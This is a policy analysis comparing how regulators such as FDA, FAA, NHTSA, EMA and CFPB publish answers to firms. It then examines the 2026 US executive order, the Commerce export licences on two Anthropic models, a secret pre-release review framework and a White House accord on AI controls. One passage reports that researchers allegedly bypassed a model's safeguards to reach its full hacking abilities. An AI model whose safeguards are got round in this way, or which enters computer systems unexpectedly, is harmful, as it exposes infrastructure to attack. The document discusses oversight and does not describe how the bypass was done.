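In its order to IDx, FDA acknowledged that it had to publish a notice classifying the device type within 30 days. It published the notice, *Medical Devices; Ophthalmic Devices; Classification of the Retinal Diagnostic Software Device* (2022), 45 months after the order, on January 21, 2022.

In August 2020, more than 17 months before the notice, FDA cleared EyeArt, a rival program from the California company Eyenuk. Eyenuk had named IDx-DR as its predicate, according to Innolitics' *K200667 · Eyenuk, Inc. · PIB · Aug 3, 2020 · Ophthalmic*.

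IDx's success spared Eyenuk a De Novo request, but Eyenuk still had to produce its own evidence. No predicate existed when Eyenuk began its trial, so it had designed the study to support a De Novo request. The trial enrolled 942 people, and the main analysis used 655 of them. EyeArt also did more than IDx-DR, since it separately detected disease severe enough to threaten sight.

By July 2026 FDA had cleared seven more products or versions in the class, according to Innolitics' *PIB · Diabetic Retinopathy Detection Device*. Five came from three rival companies and two from IDx under its later name, Digital Diagnostics. IDx spent years in discussion and got a lead of about 28 months over its first rival. A firm might reasonably prefer to go second, but IDx had little choice if it wanted to sell its product, because without a De Novo decision it faced the full class III process.

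A more recent device class covers products that keep changing, as AI models do. In September 2022 Caption Health asked FDA to classify a program that estimates how much blood the heart pumps out with each beat. FDA granted the request in February 2023 and added the class to the regulations in June 2026, almost 40 months later.

The new class covers software with a "predetermined change control plan", in which the maker describes the changes it intends to make and how it will test them. Once FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. It must tell users that the plan exists, give them a version history and describe the software's current performance.

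Such a plan could let a regulator's answer to a frontier developer apply to more than one version of a model. It would work best for changes that the developer can specify beforehand, such as stricter filters or a wider list of approved users. A developer that retrains its model may not know what new abilities will result, and the two parties cannot agree in advance on how to handle an ability that neither has thought of.

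### Aircraft get their own published conditions

The FAA, the US aviation regulator, often works out new questions about an aircraft in an issue paper, a document in which the agency and the manufacturer set out the problem, their positions and eventually the conclusion. The FAA does not usually publish issue papers, which can contain many details of an unfinished design.

If the existing safety rules do not adequately cover a novel feature, section 21.16 of the aviation regulations requires the FAA to issue special conditions, which are safety standards for one design that have the force of a regulation. The FAA publishes them in the Federal Register and normally invites comments, so outsiders can read the standard without seeing the negotiations that led to it. They usually cannot read an issue paper that settles only how a manufacturer may show that it meets a standard.

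The Boeing 787 shows why that second kind of secrecy matters. In 2007 the FAA published special conditions for the aircraft's lithium-ion batteries, including a requirement that the design prevent self-sustaining, uncontrolled rises in temperature. In January 2013 batteries failed on two 787s, one of them parked at Boston's airport, and the FAA grounded the aircraft. The National Transportation Safety Board, investigating the Boston fire, blamed a design that did not contain the failure of a single cell, and the FAA for missing the flaw during certification. Outside battery experts could read the requirement from 2007 on, but not the full analysis meant to show that Boeing had met it.

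Special conditions can also build up into a general rule. The 787's designers connected computer networks that earlier aircraft had kept apart, and the FAA issued special conditions to stop passengers or outsiders from reaching the aircraft's critical systems. The agency tried similar requirements on many other designs before it proposed general cybersecurity standards for large aircraft, engines and propellers in August 2024, more than 16 years after the first special conditions. It proposed the standards partly to save everyone the work of repeating the conditions for each design. In the meantime, each manufacturer at least had a public text to read and a binding standard to meet.

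### Google's letter about the driver

In November 2015 Google asked the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) how its standards applied to a car with no steering wheel or pedals. The standards defined a driver as the occupant sitting immediately behind the steering control. Google suggested that NHTSA could treat references to a driver as meaningless for such a car, regard the self-driving system as the driver, or treat the left front seat as the driver's position whoever sat there.

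NHTSA (2016) replied after 84 days and agreed to regard the self-driving system as the driver, because it was more reasonable to identify the driver as "whatever (as opposed to whoever) is doing the ...". The agency posted the letter on its website within days (Fortune, 2016). It routinely publishes such letters, and its searchable public file holds more than 16,000 interpretations. The Freedom of Information Act also generally requires federal agencies to make available the interpretations they adopt.

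NHTSA accepted Google's argument that the car's driver was a computer, but Google still could not certify the car. The brake standard required a foot control, and NHTSA concluded that it could not remove that requirement by interpretation. Another standard required warning lights to be visible to the driver. NHTSA had no test for whether a light was visible to a computer, so it could not confirm that the car complied. It said it would consider changing the definition of a driver by regulation and told Google to seek exemptions in the meantime.

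NHTSA also limited the letter to the facts Google had described and reserved the right to revoke it, so another carmaker could not rely on it as Eyenuk relied on the IDx-DR decision. But other carmakers, lawmakers and safety groups could still see, standard by standard, which obstacles NHTSA was willing to remove by interpretation and which would need a new rule or an exemption.

The rulemaking was slow. NHTSA asked for comments on regulatory barriers in 2018, gave advance notice of a rule in 2019, proposed one on crash protection in March 2020 and completed it in March 2022. The final rule, *Occupant Protection for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2022), rewrote standards that had been written for vehicles with a driver's seat or a steering wheel. The agency estimated that manufacturers would save about $995 on each car that no longer needed manual controls. Many commenters supported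 the proposal, but many others thought it was premature.

The rule came six years after the letter but did not address the letter's central point. NHTSA did not extend the definition of "driver" to automated systems, although it might return to the subject later, according to Hogan Lovells' *NHTSA issues occupant protection safety standards for automated driving system equipped vehicles*. The omission was intentional, according to Land Line's *NHTSA finalizes ‘first-of-its-kind’ rule for automated vehicle occupants*. Google's self-driving business, which had asked the question, changed its product long before NHTSA finished even part of the rule. In 2017 the business, by then called Waymo, had retired its small prototype and was putting its system into ordinary vehicles with steering wheels.

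### European opinions that drug companies can rely on

The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the EU, gives drug developers confidential scientific advice about their studies. If a new research method is still immature, EMA can give its developer confidential qualification advice on what evidence to collect. If the evidence is ready, EMA can issue a qualification opinion that the method is acceptable for a specific use. EMA publishes a draft of the opinion for public consultation, and then the final version.

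In March 2025 EMA announced its first qualification opinion on an AI-based method. The tool, AIM-NASH, helps pathologists judge the severity of a fatty liver disease called MASH in biopsies from clinical trials. Pathologists often disagree about these samples, which makes it harder to tell whether a drug works. EMA concluded that one expert pathologist using AIM-NASH gave more consistent readings than the usual method, a consensus of three pathologists working without it. The agency will now accept MASH biopsy readings from clinical trials as scientifically valid when drug companies obtain them with the tool.

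PathAI, the company behind AIM-NASH, had good reason to want this opinion published, because the tool is useful to a drug company only if the company knows that EMA will accept the results. Exposure can be a gain for a company that sells to other regulated firms, since its customers need to read the regulator's answer, although it was always counted as a loss in the illustrative calculation for a firm deciding whether to ask a regulator. Some AI companies could gain in the same way, such as those that sell safety tests or monitoring software to model developers, but a frontier developer that has just found a hacking ability in its model generally wouldn't.

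The opinion covers one use of one tool, with the model locked, and a major change would require a new qualification. It does not set a standard for every AI tool in pathology. A competitor can learn from the published evidence what persuaded the agency, but would still have to persuade the agency about its own product.

### Upstart's letter ended without a rule

In September 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which enforces US consumer finance law, issued its first no-action letter. It went to Upstart, an online lender whose model considered applicants' education and work history as well as their credit records. Such data might help people with short credit histories, but it might also disadvantage groups that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act protects, since where people study and work is related to their race and sex. The letter covered that law and the model as Upstart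 had described it.

In return, Upstart agreed to test its model for discrimination, compare its decisions with those of a more traditional model, and send the bureau information about its lending and compliance. The CFPB published the letter and Upstart's application, and in August 2019 it published some results. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the traditional one, and the average interest rate on approved loans was 16% lower. The bureau reported no disparities by race, sex or age that called for further analysis under the plan. Upstart ran these tests itself, and the public did not receive the data needed to repeat them.

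In 2020 an outside advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, found a possible problem by another method. It submitted loan applications that differed only in the applicant's college, and reported that a hypothetical graduate of Howard, a historically Black university, would pay about $3,500 more over five years than a graduate of New York University. A few test applications cannot establish how a model treats borrowers in general. But the group had a letter and a named company to investigate because the CFPB had given its assurance publicly.

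The CFPB issued a new letter in November 2020, for up to three years. In 2022 Upstart told the bureau that it wanted to add many variables to its model. The bureau needed time to review them, so Upstart asked to end the letter and make the changes without waiting. The CFPB agreed that June. The letter had nothing like FDA's change control plan, which would have let the two sides agree in advance which changes needed review.

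After nearly five years, the letter had led to no rule on using education or employment data in lending. In May 2022 the bureau told lenders in a public circular that they must give applicants specific reasons for a refusal even when an algorithm makes the decision, but that was a different question from Upstart's. In September it ended the policy under which it had issued such letters.

### What made the answers public

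| Question | What stayed private | What came out | Why it came out | General rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye-diagnosis program | FDA's early advice | Decision, trial results and requirements | Statutory duty; rivals could use the decision | Yes, 45 months after the decision |
| Aircraft network security | Issue papers and much of the compliance evidence | Special conditions for each design | Special conditions are regulations | Proposed after more than 16 years |
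| Car without a human driver | Little of the agency's reasoning | The full letter | Agency practice, with FOIA behind it | Partial, after six years |
| Liver-biopsy tool | Any earlier advice | Opinion and supporting evidence | EMA's procedure; drug companies needed to rely on it | No; the opinion covers one tool |
| Credit model | The model's details and most of the data | Letter, application and some results | The bureau's own policy | None |

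A statutory duty to publish helps, but officials can miss the deadline. FDA took 45 months to publish a notice that was due in 30 days. The device class was still useful in the meantime because Eyenuk could name IDx-DR as its predicate. If later applicants can use a decision, they have a reason to keep its text available and clear. So does the regulator, because officials can point the next applicant to the decision instead of starting again.

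A regulator that publishes only by choice can also stop. The CFPB published Upstart's results under one director and abandoned the programme under another. NHTSA's practice of publishing interpretations has been much more durable. But the letters themselves are weaker guidance for other firms, because the agency can limit each one to the facts of the firm that asked.

Five cases are too few to establish a general pattern, and cases that left no public trace are missing from the comparison because they are hard to find. The five cases still suggest that if a developer needs no formal decision before releasing a frontier model, officials have nothing they must publish and the next developer has nothing to cite. The US executive order of June 2026 expressly creates no licensing requirement, so a private conversation under it need not lead to the kind of decision that made IDx's question public.

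### Should a regulator warn first or write a rule?

Legal scholars disagree about how long a regulator should rely on informal answers. Tim Wu's *Agency Threats* (2011) defends their use while an industry is new. By a threat, Wu means a warning that an agency may act against some conduct, for example in a letter, a speech or a private meeting. An agency that writes a rule early may have to guess how the technology will develop, and a rule based on a wrong guess is hard to remove. A warning is much easier to drop. Wu thinks agencies should move to formal law once the industry has settled enough for them to understand it.

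Nathan Cortez argues in *Regulating Disruptive Innovation* (2014) that agencies often fail to move from informal guidance to binding rules. His main example is the FDA's treatment of medical software. The agency drafted a policy in the late 1980s, never made it final and withdrew it in 2005, by which time software had spread through medicine. Firms and officials had grown used to the informal arrangements, which made binding rules harder to introduce. Cortez wants agencies to act earlier and to design rules that deal with uncertainty, for example by including an expiry date. He accepts threats of regulation as a short step towards binding action.

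NHTSA's experience gives some support to both Wu and Cortez. A rule written in 2016 around Google's prototype would have fitted a car that the company soon abandoned, the kind of mistake Wu wants to avoid. But the agency said in 2016 that it would consider updating the definition of a driver, and by 2022 it had completed a large rule without doing so. Upstart's case fits Cortez better. The CFPB had a willing firm and nearly five years of data but wrote no rule based on them. But neither agency was threatening anyone, so these cases test the argument about delay more than the argument about warnings.

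The strongest evidence against accepting long delay comes from FDA, the agency Cortez criticised. In 2018 it produced binding public requirements for a new kind of medical AI within 89 days of an application. Congress had made this possible by creating the De Novo process in 1997 and simplifying it in 2012, letting makers ask for a new class without first submitting a 510(k) and being turned down. FDA only had to decide about one product, using trial data, and the law made that decision a standard for others, so the speed did not depend on FDA getting better at predicting technology in general. Wu's worry about premature rules applies less here, because FDA wrote the requirements after years of discussion and a completed trial. The comparison is weaker if a frontier developer needs an answer within weeks, without the seven years available here to work out how to test its model.

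Aviation offers a compromise compatible with both scholars' positions. Special conditions bind the manufacturer at once but apply only to its design, so a mistake does not affect the whole industry, and the FAA can revise the text for the next aircraft. The drawback is that the FAA may keep issuing special conditions instead of writing a general rule. The 16 years before the cybersecurity proposal suggest that an agency can become as comfortable with repeated special conditions as with repeated warnings.

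For *Federal Agency Guidance and the Power to Bind* (2019), Nicholas Parrillo interviewed 135 people in agencies, companies and advocacy groups about guidance that has no binding force, and found that firms often follow it anyway. A firm that needs an agency's approval for its products does not want to argue with the officials who grant it. A firm under continuous supervision wants to stay on good terms with its supervisors. Compliance staff may also press their firm to follow the agency's view, and a firm that fears a ruinous penalty may not want to test whether the guidance is right.

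FDA's Pre-Submissions fit this account well. A maker may reject the feedback, but it will later have to explain why to the agency whose permission it needs. Upstart's departure also fits, because it did not need the CFPB's approval to lend. It could give up the letter when it became inconvenient and accept a higher risk of enforcement. Frontier developers in the US fall between the two. They need no licence to release a model, but they deal repeatedly with the same few officials, and the government is a customer for some of them.

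Parrillo found that officials often stick to their guidance because an exception for one firm brings complaints from others and takes time to justify. Other firms can't complain about an exception made in a private conversation if they don't know about it, so private advice can be more flexible than public guidance and can also treat firms less equally.

Together, his interviews and Cortez's history suggest why informal answers last so long. If firms already follow the advice, officials get the behaviour they want without drafting a rule, taking comments or defending the result in court. In the hacking case, a developer that quietly accepts a restriction on its release gives the regulator no reason to write it into a rule. A rival with the same question would give the regulator a reason, but only if it could insist on a formal decision.

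## What has the US government told frontier developers in private?

No US law requires a frontier developer to get a formal decision before releasing a model. Since 2024 the government has dealt with the leading companies mainly through confidential tests. In the summer of 2026 it added a private order, an informal request and a framework it showed to companies but did not publish.

Outsiders can check some of this record much better than the rest. The president's executive order and the announcements of testing agreements are public, and companies have publicly described what officials told them. But outsiders know the framework's contents mainly from reporters' anonymous sources.

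### Tests that the companies agreed to

In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a memorandum of understanding with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). These were the first such agreements between the government and the industry, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the change as a break with regulation "used under the guise of national security", but the centre's main work stayed much the same, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

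On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two older agreements, which a spokesperson called "ongoing," according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some on unreleased advanced models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. Developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what a model can do without them. Evaluators from elsewhere in government may take part, and some testing can happen in classified settings.

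The May announcement gives the number of evaluations but doesn't list the models, the results or any confidentiality terms. In September 2025, NIST (2025) referred readers to blog posts in which OpenAI and Anthropic described security improvements they had made after CAISI's tests. The public therefore learned about the fixes from the companies, which chose what to describe. CAISI published its own assessment of GLM-5.2, but the Chinese company Z.ai had already released that model, so the assessment could not affect its launch.

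CAISI cannot stop a release, so it somewhat resembles NASA's reporting system for pilots. But NASA is separate from the aviation regulator, while CAISI belongs to the department that runs most export controls. Lutnick had made CAISI the industry's main contact in government, and about five weeks after the May announcement he signed the order that led Anthropic to switch off two models. Public accounts trace that order to a warning from another company, not to CAISI's tests. Even so, a developer that hands over an unguarded model has reason to ask who else in government will see the test results.

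The centre also lacks permanent legal standing. Its previous director, Collin Burns, held the post for four days, and The Washington Post reported that White House officials had worried about his ties to Anthropic, where he used to work. A developer whose protection depends on an understanding with CAISI's staff may lose that protection when the director changes.

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because Trump ordered agencies in September to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The executive order of June 2 gave other agencies the lead on the classified tests.

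### The order of June 2, step by step

Trump planned to sign the order in May but called off the ceremony at the last minute. SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026) quotes him telling reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it", and cites reports that several technology executives had objected. The May draft would have given the government access to certain models for up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's analysis. The signed order allows up to 30 days.

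The public text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process that the developer in the hacking case could follow:

1. Officials create a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack, and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cyber-defence agency CISA lead this work and consult the Commerce Department.
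2. The developer asks whether its model is covered. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
3. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, which get early access to help secure critical infrastructure such as power and hospitals.

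The order counts the 30 days back from the release to trusted partners, though people often describe them as a wait before public release. It sets no length for the partner stage, so the public may wait much longer. Thirty days is also a maximum, so a developer that offered three days of access would still be within the wording. The order doesn't specify what happens if officials find something alarming on the last day.

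Officials can share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", but developers may have trouble using them because the testing process is classified. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) advises developers to consider which staff will need security clearances. An engineer without one might have to fix a weakness without seeing the full test that exposed it.

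In the second section's sum, the order reduces the harm from exposure but does little about the harm from enforcement. It calls for rules on confidentiality, intellectual property and insider risk, but promises no immunity for what a developer discloses. It also directs the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers. That instruction is aimed at attackers, so a developer that tested its model on its own copy of a network probably has little to fear from it. The order creates no enforceable rights, so a developer whose secrets leaked would need a separate agreement or another law in order to sue.

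Under the order's best-known clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new AI models. Officials therefore cannot cite that section as the source of a licensing power, but the clause does not forbid them to use a power they get from another law. A later clause expressly preserves departments' existing legal authority. Commerce used such an authority ten days after Trump signed the order.

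### Commerce requires a licence for two models

Lutnick's June 12 letter to Anthropic was an "is informed" letter. Its licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 applied even to foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The two products used the same underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public with safeguards and offered Mythos 5, with some of those safeguards lifted, to a smaller group (National Law Review, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, 2026).

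Anthropic switched off both products for everyone because, it said, it could not block only foreign users at short notice. Many of its customers had built the models into their own software, so an American company would also have had to stop its foreign employees from using the models through an internal tool or an automated agent.

Commerce relied on two existing legal grounds, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026). One was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other was section 744.22 of the export regulations, the rule on foreign military intelligence. Commerce's interpretation of them was new. The department appeared to treat the model itself as the controlled item and access to it as an export.

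Export law is easier to apply when a company sends someone a file or a machine than when a foreign user types a question into a model on an American server. Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, asks whether the company in the second case exports the model's weights, its answer or its general capability. He expects officials to settle such questions through individual enforcement decisions, which can add up to something like a rule before anyone has written one. The FAA's special conditions for aircraft also added up, but the FAA published each of them, while other developers had to work out the Anthropic precedent from news reports and Anthropic's statements.

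They also got conflicting accounts of why the government had acted. According to press reports, another US company told officials that researchers had bypassed the safeguards and could use the model's full hacking abilities. Anthropic called the matter narrow, and at least one security researcher who had seen the work described it as defensive research. Another report, from a single source, said officials were partly worried about a China-linked group that had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said officials had never raised this with the company.

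A rival would respond differently to each of these accounts. If weak safeguards prompted the order, the rival should improve its filters. If the government feared that a foreign group would copy the model, the rival should check its customers and its security. In a short public explanation, the government could have told other developers which problem to work on without describing the method of attack.

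On June 26, two weeks after the first letter, Lutnick sent another letter that let "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees use Mythos 5 and exempted Anthropic's foreign staff. Anthropic said the government had approved access for a group of US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not relax the restriction on Fable 5.

Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, though only for a small group. This suggests that officials cared at least as much about who used the model as about how well its filters worked. They could name every organisation with access to Mythos 5, while Fable 5 had been open to the public. Commerce lifted the remaining restrictions at the end of the month.

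### OpenAI limits a launch on request

OpenAI announced its GPT-5.6 models on the day of Lutnick's second letter. It had already shown them to the government. At the government's request, it released them first to "a small group of trusted partners" whose participation it had told officials about. The company called this a "short-term step" while it worked with the administration on the framework and a repeatable process for later releases. The government cleared GPT-5.6 for broad release in July.

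On June 26, Anthropic and OpenAI were in nearly the same position. Each could offer a powerful model to selected organisations known to the government, but not yet to everyone. A licensing order backed by criminal penalties restricted Anthropic, while OpenAI had agreed to a request.

It is hard to tell how free OpenAI was to refuse. It knew what Commerce had done to Anthropic two weeks earlier, and its announcement doesn't describe what officials said would happen if it declined. But OpenAI could have agreed for other reasons, since a limited launch let defenders use the models first and cooperation gave the company a chance to influence the framework. It also had an interest in presenting the arrangement as friendly, so its announcement is better evidence of what happened than of why OpenAI agreed.

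The case is still more informative about how advice might work in ordinary conditions than the June 12 order is. OpenAI had a model ready, officials asked it to limit the launch, and it agreed without a formal decision. The public learned of the request because OpenAI chose to announce it. Other developers could read that officials wanted a limited launch, but not which test result had worried them or what had changed by July.

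### A framework that the companies could read

The June order gave officials 60 days, until August 1, to design the voluntary framework. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google saw a draft and sent back joint edits. On August 3 an unnamed White House official said that the work was finished by the deadline and that talks with many more companies were under way, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*.

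The same official said that the government would not necessarily broadcast something just because it was unclassified. The order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. Keeping the framework private was therefore the administration's choice, and it could publish the framework without revealing how the NSA tests a model. Outsiders have since demanded publication in letters and a FOIA lawsuit.

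On August 4, officials went through the framework with companies at the White House. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. Several people briefed on the meetings then described the framework's contents to Axios, which published their account in *Inside Trump's AI framework*. The table compares that account with the text of the order.

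| Question | Order of June 2 | Anonymous account of the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Models above a classified threshold for hacking ability | Closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks; no clear definition of either |
| Does it cover open models? | No separate treatment | No; nothing in it restricts them after release |
| When do developers hand a model over? | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | As close to public release as possible |
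| Who reviews the model? | The NSA's director decides whether it is covered | Officials from several parts of the administration |
| How do officials protect it? | Terms to be set by the framework | Secure storage, limits on employees' access and detailed logs |
| Who are the trusted partners? | Developers and government choose together | Still unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

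The exclusion of open models, whose weights anyone can download, is the most surprising entry. Nobody can withdraw published weights, so a review before release would do more good for an open model than for a closed one with the same hacking ability. If the account is right, the developer in the hacking case could avoid the review by publishing its weights.

Few companies would give away a model that may have cost billions of dollars just to escape a 30-day review. The exclusion matters more for developers that intended to publish their weights anyway. Outsiders can only guess at the reason for it, because they have neither the text nor an explanation from a named source. The administration may have wanted to avoid discouraging open models. It may also have thought that a review built around selected partners made little sense for a model that anyone could soon download.

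The reason for the reported advice to hand models over late is clearer. A model's abilities and safeguards can change until shortly before launch, so a test of an early version may mislead officials. But when a model is nearly ready, the developer may already have bought computing capacity and promised customers a date. Fixing a serious problem then costs more, and officials will be under more pressure to accept a smaller fix. The order lets developers ask about models still "under development", which would leave more time to fix problems.

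The vague definition could cause trouble even for companies that attended the briefing. Two developers with similar test results might disagree about whether their models are "state-of-the-art", and the phrase will cover different models in a year. The written framework may be more precise than the Axios account, since people who describe a briefing often leave out definitions and exceptions. Axios had several sources, which makes the main points more credible, but the sources may all have been repeating the same briefing.

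OpenAI later submitted GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, to the government. If the framework had been public, an outside expert could have compared its terms with how long officials had Astra, who got it next and whether OpenAI had to change anything. Because it isn't public, outsiders can't tell whether a restriction on a particular launch came from the framework, a separate conversation or the company's own judgement.

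### A public accord about company controls

On September 29, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump posted the two-page document on his social network, Truth Social. Under it, each company agrees to:

- run internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats;
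- give an internal team the job of checking that those controls work;
- bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator;
- have an independent committee of its board oversee the process and make sure that the company fixes the problems found.

The accord created no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord names no government auditor and no common testing method. But the signatories accepted that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

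On December 3, officials met the signatories to set dates, with SpaceX attending in place of xAI. According to CNA (2026), the White House said the companies had agreed that by December 31, 2026, they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors, and announce how they would introduce controls to stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways. They also committed to minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, and would "aim" to have their board committees meet by then.

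These dates make the accord easier to check than the framework. A journalist can ask each company on January 1 whether it has hired an auditor, and anyone can compare the answer with the published commitment. The auditors' findings are harder to check because, under the accord, the auditors report to the board committee and the companies don't have to publish the results.

The accord also covers a different issue from the framework. In the hacking case, the model broke into a test network because engineers told it to. The accord's controls on unintended hacking would not determine whether the developer may now sell that ability, or to whom. The framework covers that decision, through its threshold, review period and trusted partners. The administration has therefore published the commitments on how companies should organise their oversight, but kept private the text that bears most directly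 on a release.

In its December 3 statement, the White House also showed that officials can publish a conclusion from private discussions without the technical details. Officials and companies had discussed recent discoveries by AI companies that bear on cryptography, the mathematics that protects passwords, payments and messages. The White House repeated the government's assessment that these discoveries "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". A similar sentence about GPT-5.6 or Fable 5 might have been useful to other developers without helping attackers, though the developers would also have needed to know the reasons.

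### Is the review licensing in practice?

The order makes participation in the framework voluntary, and Levi and colleagues find no penalty in it for staying out. The framework therefore isn't a licensing scheme, in which a company must have permission before it can lawfully do something. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the US ahead in AI. The people who described the framework to Axios also didn't mention a power to refuse a release.

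The order imposed a full licensing requirement on Anthropic, but it is uncertain how much it reveals about other developers. It came from export law, covered one company and lasted less than three weeks. Anthropic was also already in a dispute with the administration. In March the Pentagon had designated it a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons. A federal judge later called the designation "Orwellian". Officials might have been gentler with a company they were on better terms with. A court might also reject Commerce's new reading of export law if a company challenged it.

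A request can still be hard to refuse even if the threat behind it is unlikely to be carried out. As an invented example, suppose a developer counts a limited launch as a loss of 3 points and an order that takes its model off the market as a loss of 20. The developer is better off accepting the limited launch if it thinks refusing would raise the chance of such an order by more than 15 percentage points. After June 12, a cautious board could easily have believed that. The real gap between the two losses may be larger, since an order can also drive customers to competitors.

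Developers also have ordinary commercial reasons to take part. Levi and colleagues warn that a company that stays out may find it harder to win government contracts, use federal cybersecurity resources or become a trusted partner. Still, a government can reasonably prefer suppliers that let it test their products, and a company with few government customers would feel less of this pressure. Companies' participation is therefore weak evidence that anyone forced them to take part.

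The best evidence would be a frontier developer that refused a review, released its model anyway and faced no consequences. Such a case is unlikely soon, because all five leading US developers had agreed to CAISI's tests by May 2026. The closest case is GPT-5.6, but its developer complied.

The review is legally voluntary, but the largest developers would probably find it hard to refuse. Critics who call it licensing are right about the pressure. But unlike this review, an ordinary licensing system would give developers a standard they can read in advance, a formal decision with reasons, and usually a way to appeal.

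## Who is affected by the secrecy of the US framework, and can it be opened?

The US government has withheld the test that decides which models its framework covers, the procedure that developers and officials follow, and the list of trusted partners. Secrecy is easiest to justify for the test and hardest to justify for the procedure. The clearest harm so far was to a company that builds products on frontier models, but it was caused by the export order of June 2026, not the framework. A FOIA lawsuit might make the government release part of the text, but courts seldom overrule the government on national security.

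### What would publication give away?

Suppose the government announced that it reviews every model that takes over a certain test network in more than half of its attempts. A developer could avoid the review by training its model to succeed only 45% of the time on that network, without weakening it elsewhere. A hostile intelligence service would learn what level of attack worries American officials, and perhaps which defences they expect to fail. If officials also published the test problems, they could end up in later models' training data and make those models' scores much less meaningful.

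These are good reasons to keep the threshold secret, but secrecy hides it better from hostile states than from large developers. Developers can ask officials whether a model is covered, and each answer narrows the range where the threshold could be. Unlike a newcomer, a developer that asks about many versions of its models will learn roughly where the threshold is.

Officials say they drew the list of trusted partners from confidential customer lists they received for national security purposes, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026). A published list would help rivals poach those customers. It would also show thieves which organisations can use a powerful hacking tool, so they could look for the one with the weakest security. But these reasons for secrecy don't apply to the criteria for choosing partners, the number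 of partners in each industry or the application process.

Secrecy is hardest to justify for the procedure. Details of where officials store an unreleased model could help someone steal it, but officials could redact them. Officials may also want to change the procedure after the first few reviews, which is harder once outsiders rely on a published text. They could date each version and announce when a new one replaces it.

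The White House has argued that aspects of the evaluation must stay secret and that national-security tests could contain classified information, according to TechRadar's *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI safety*. That is a reason to withhold the tests, but it doesn't explain why outsiders may not read how long the government can keep a model, who decides, or what protects the developer's secrets.

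### Customers, investors and legislators

Protect Democracy, a non-profit that works against authoritarian government in the US, sued to obtain the framework on September 1. With the suit, it filed sworn declarations from people who say they need to read the text. The declarations are made under oath, but Protect Democracy chose the witnesses, who were trying to show a judge that the request was urgent.

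*Declaration of Arthur E. Rothrock in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (Rothrock, 2026) gives the most concrete account. Rothrock runs Legion LegalTech, a small company that makes litigation software. On June 12, Legion lost access to Fable 5 without notice while two of its engineers were using the model and Rothrock had four large projects under way. Legion sued the government on June 23 and got access back on June 30. Rothrock never learned why officials had acted, or how they chose the organisations that got Mythos 5 back before everyone else.

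That is direct evidence of disruption, although Rothrock gives no figure for the cost. Legion had not yet launched a product that depended on Fable 5, so its customers did not lose service. The rest of his declaration is about plans and fears. He says he may have to move engineers from new products to backup models. His other developers are in Canada, and he doesn't know whether the framework restricts access by nationality, as the June 12 order did.

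Rothrock argues that he can't judge whether a backup is worth the money without reading the framework. Reading it might not be enough, because officials could follow it fully and still switch off a model under export law, as they did in June. Legion would also need to know when Commerce intends to use its export powers.

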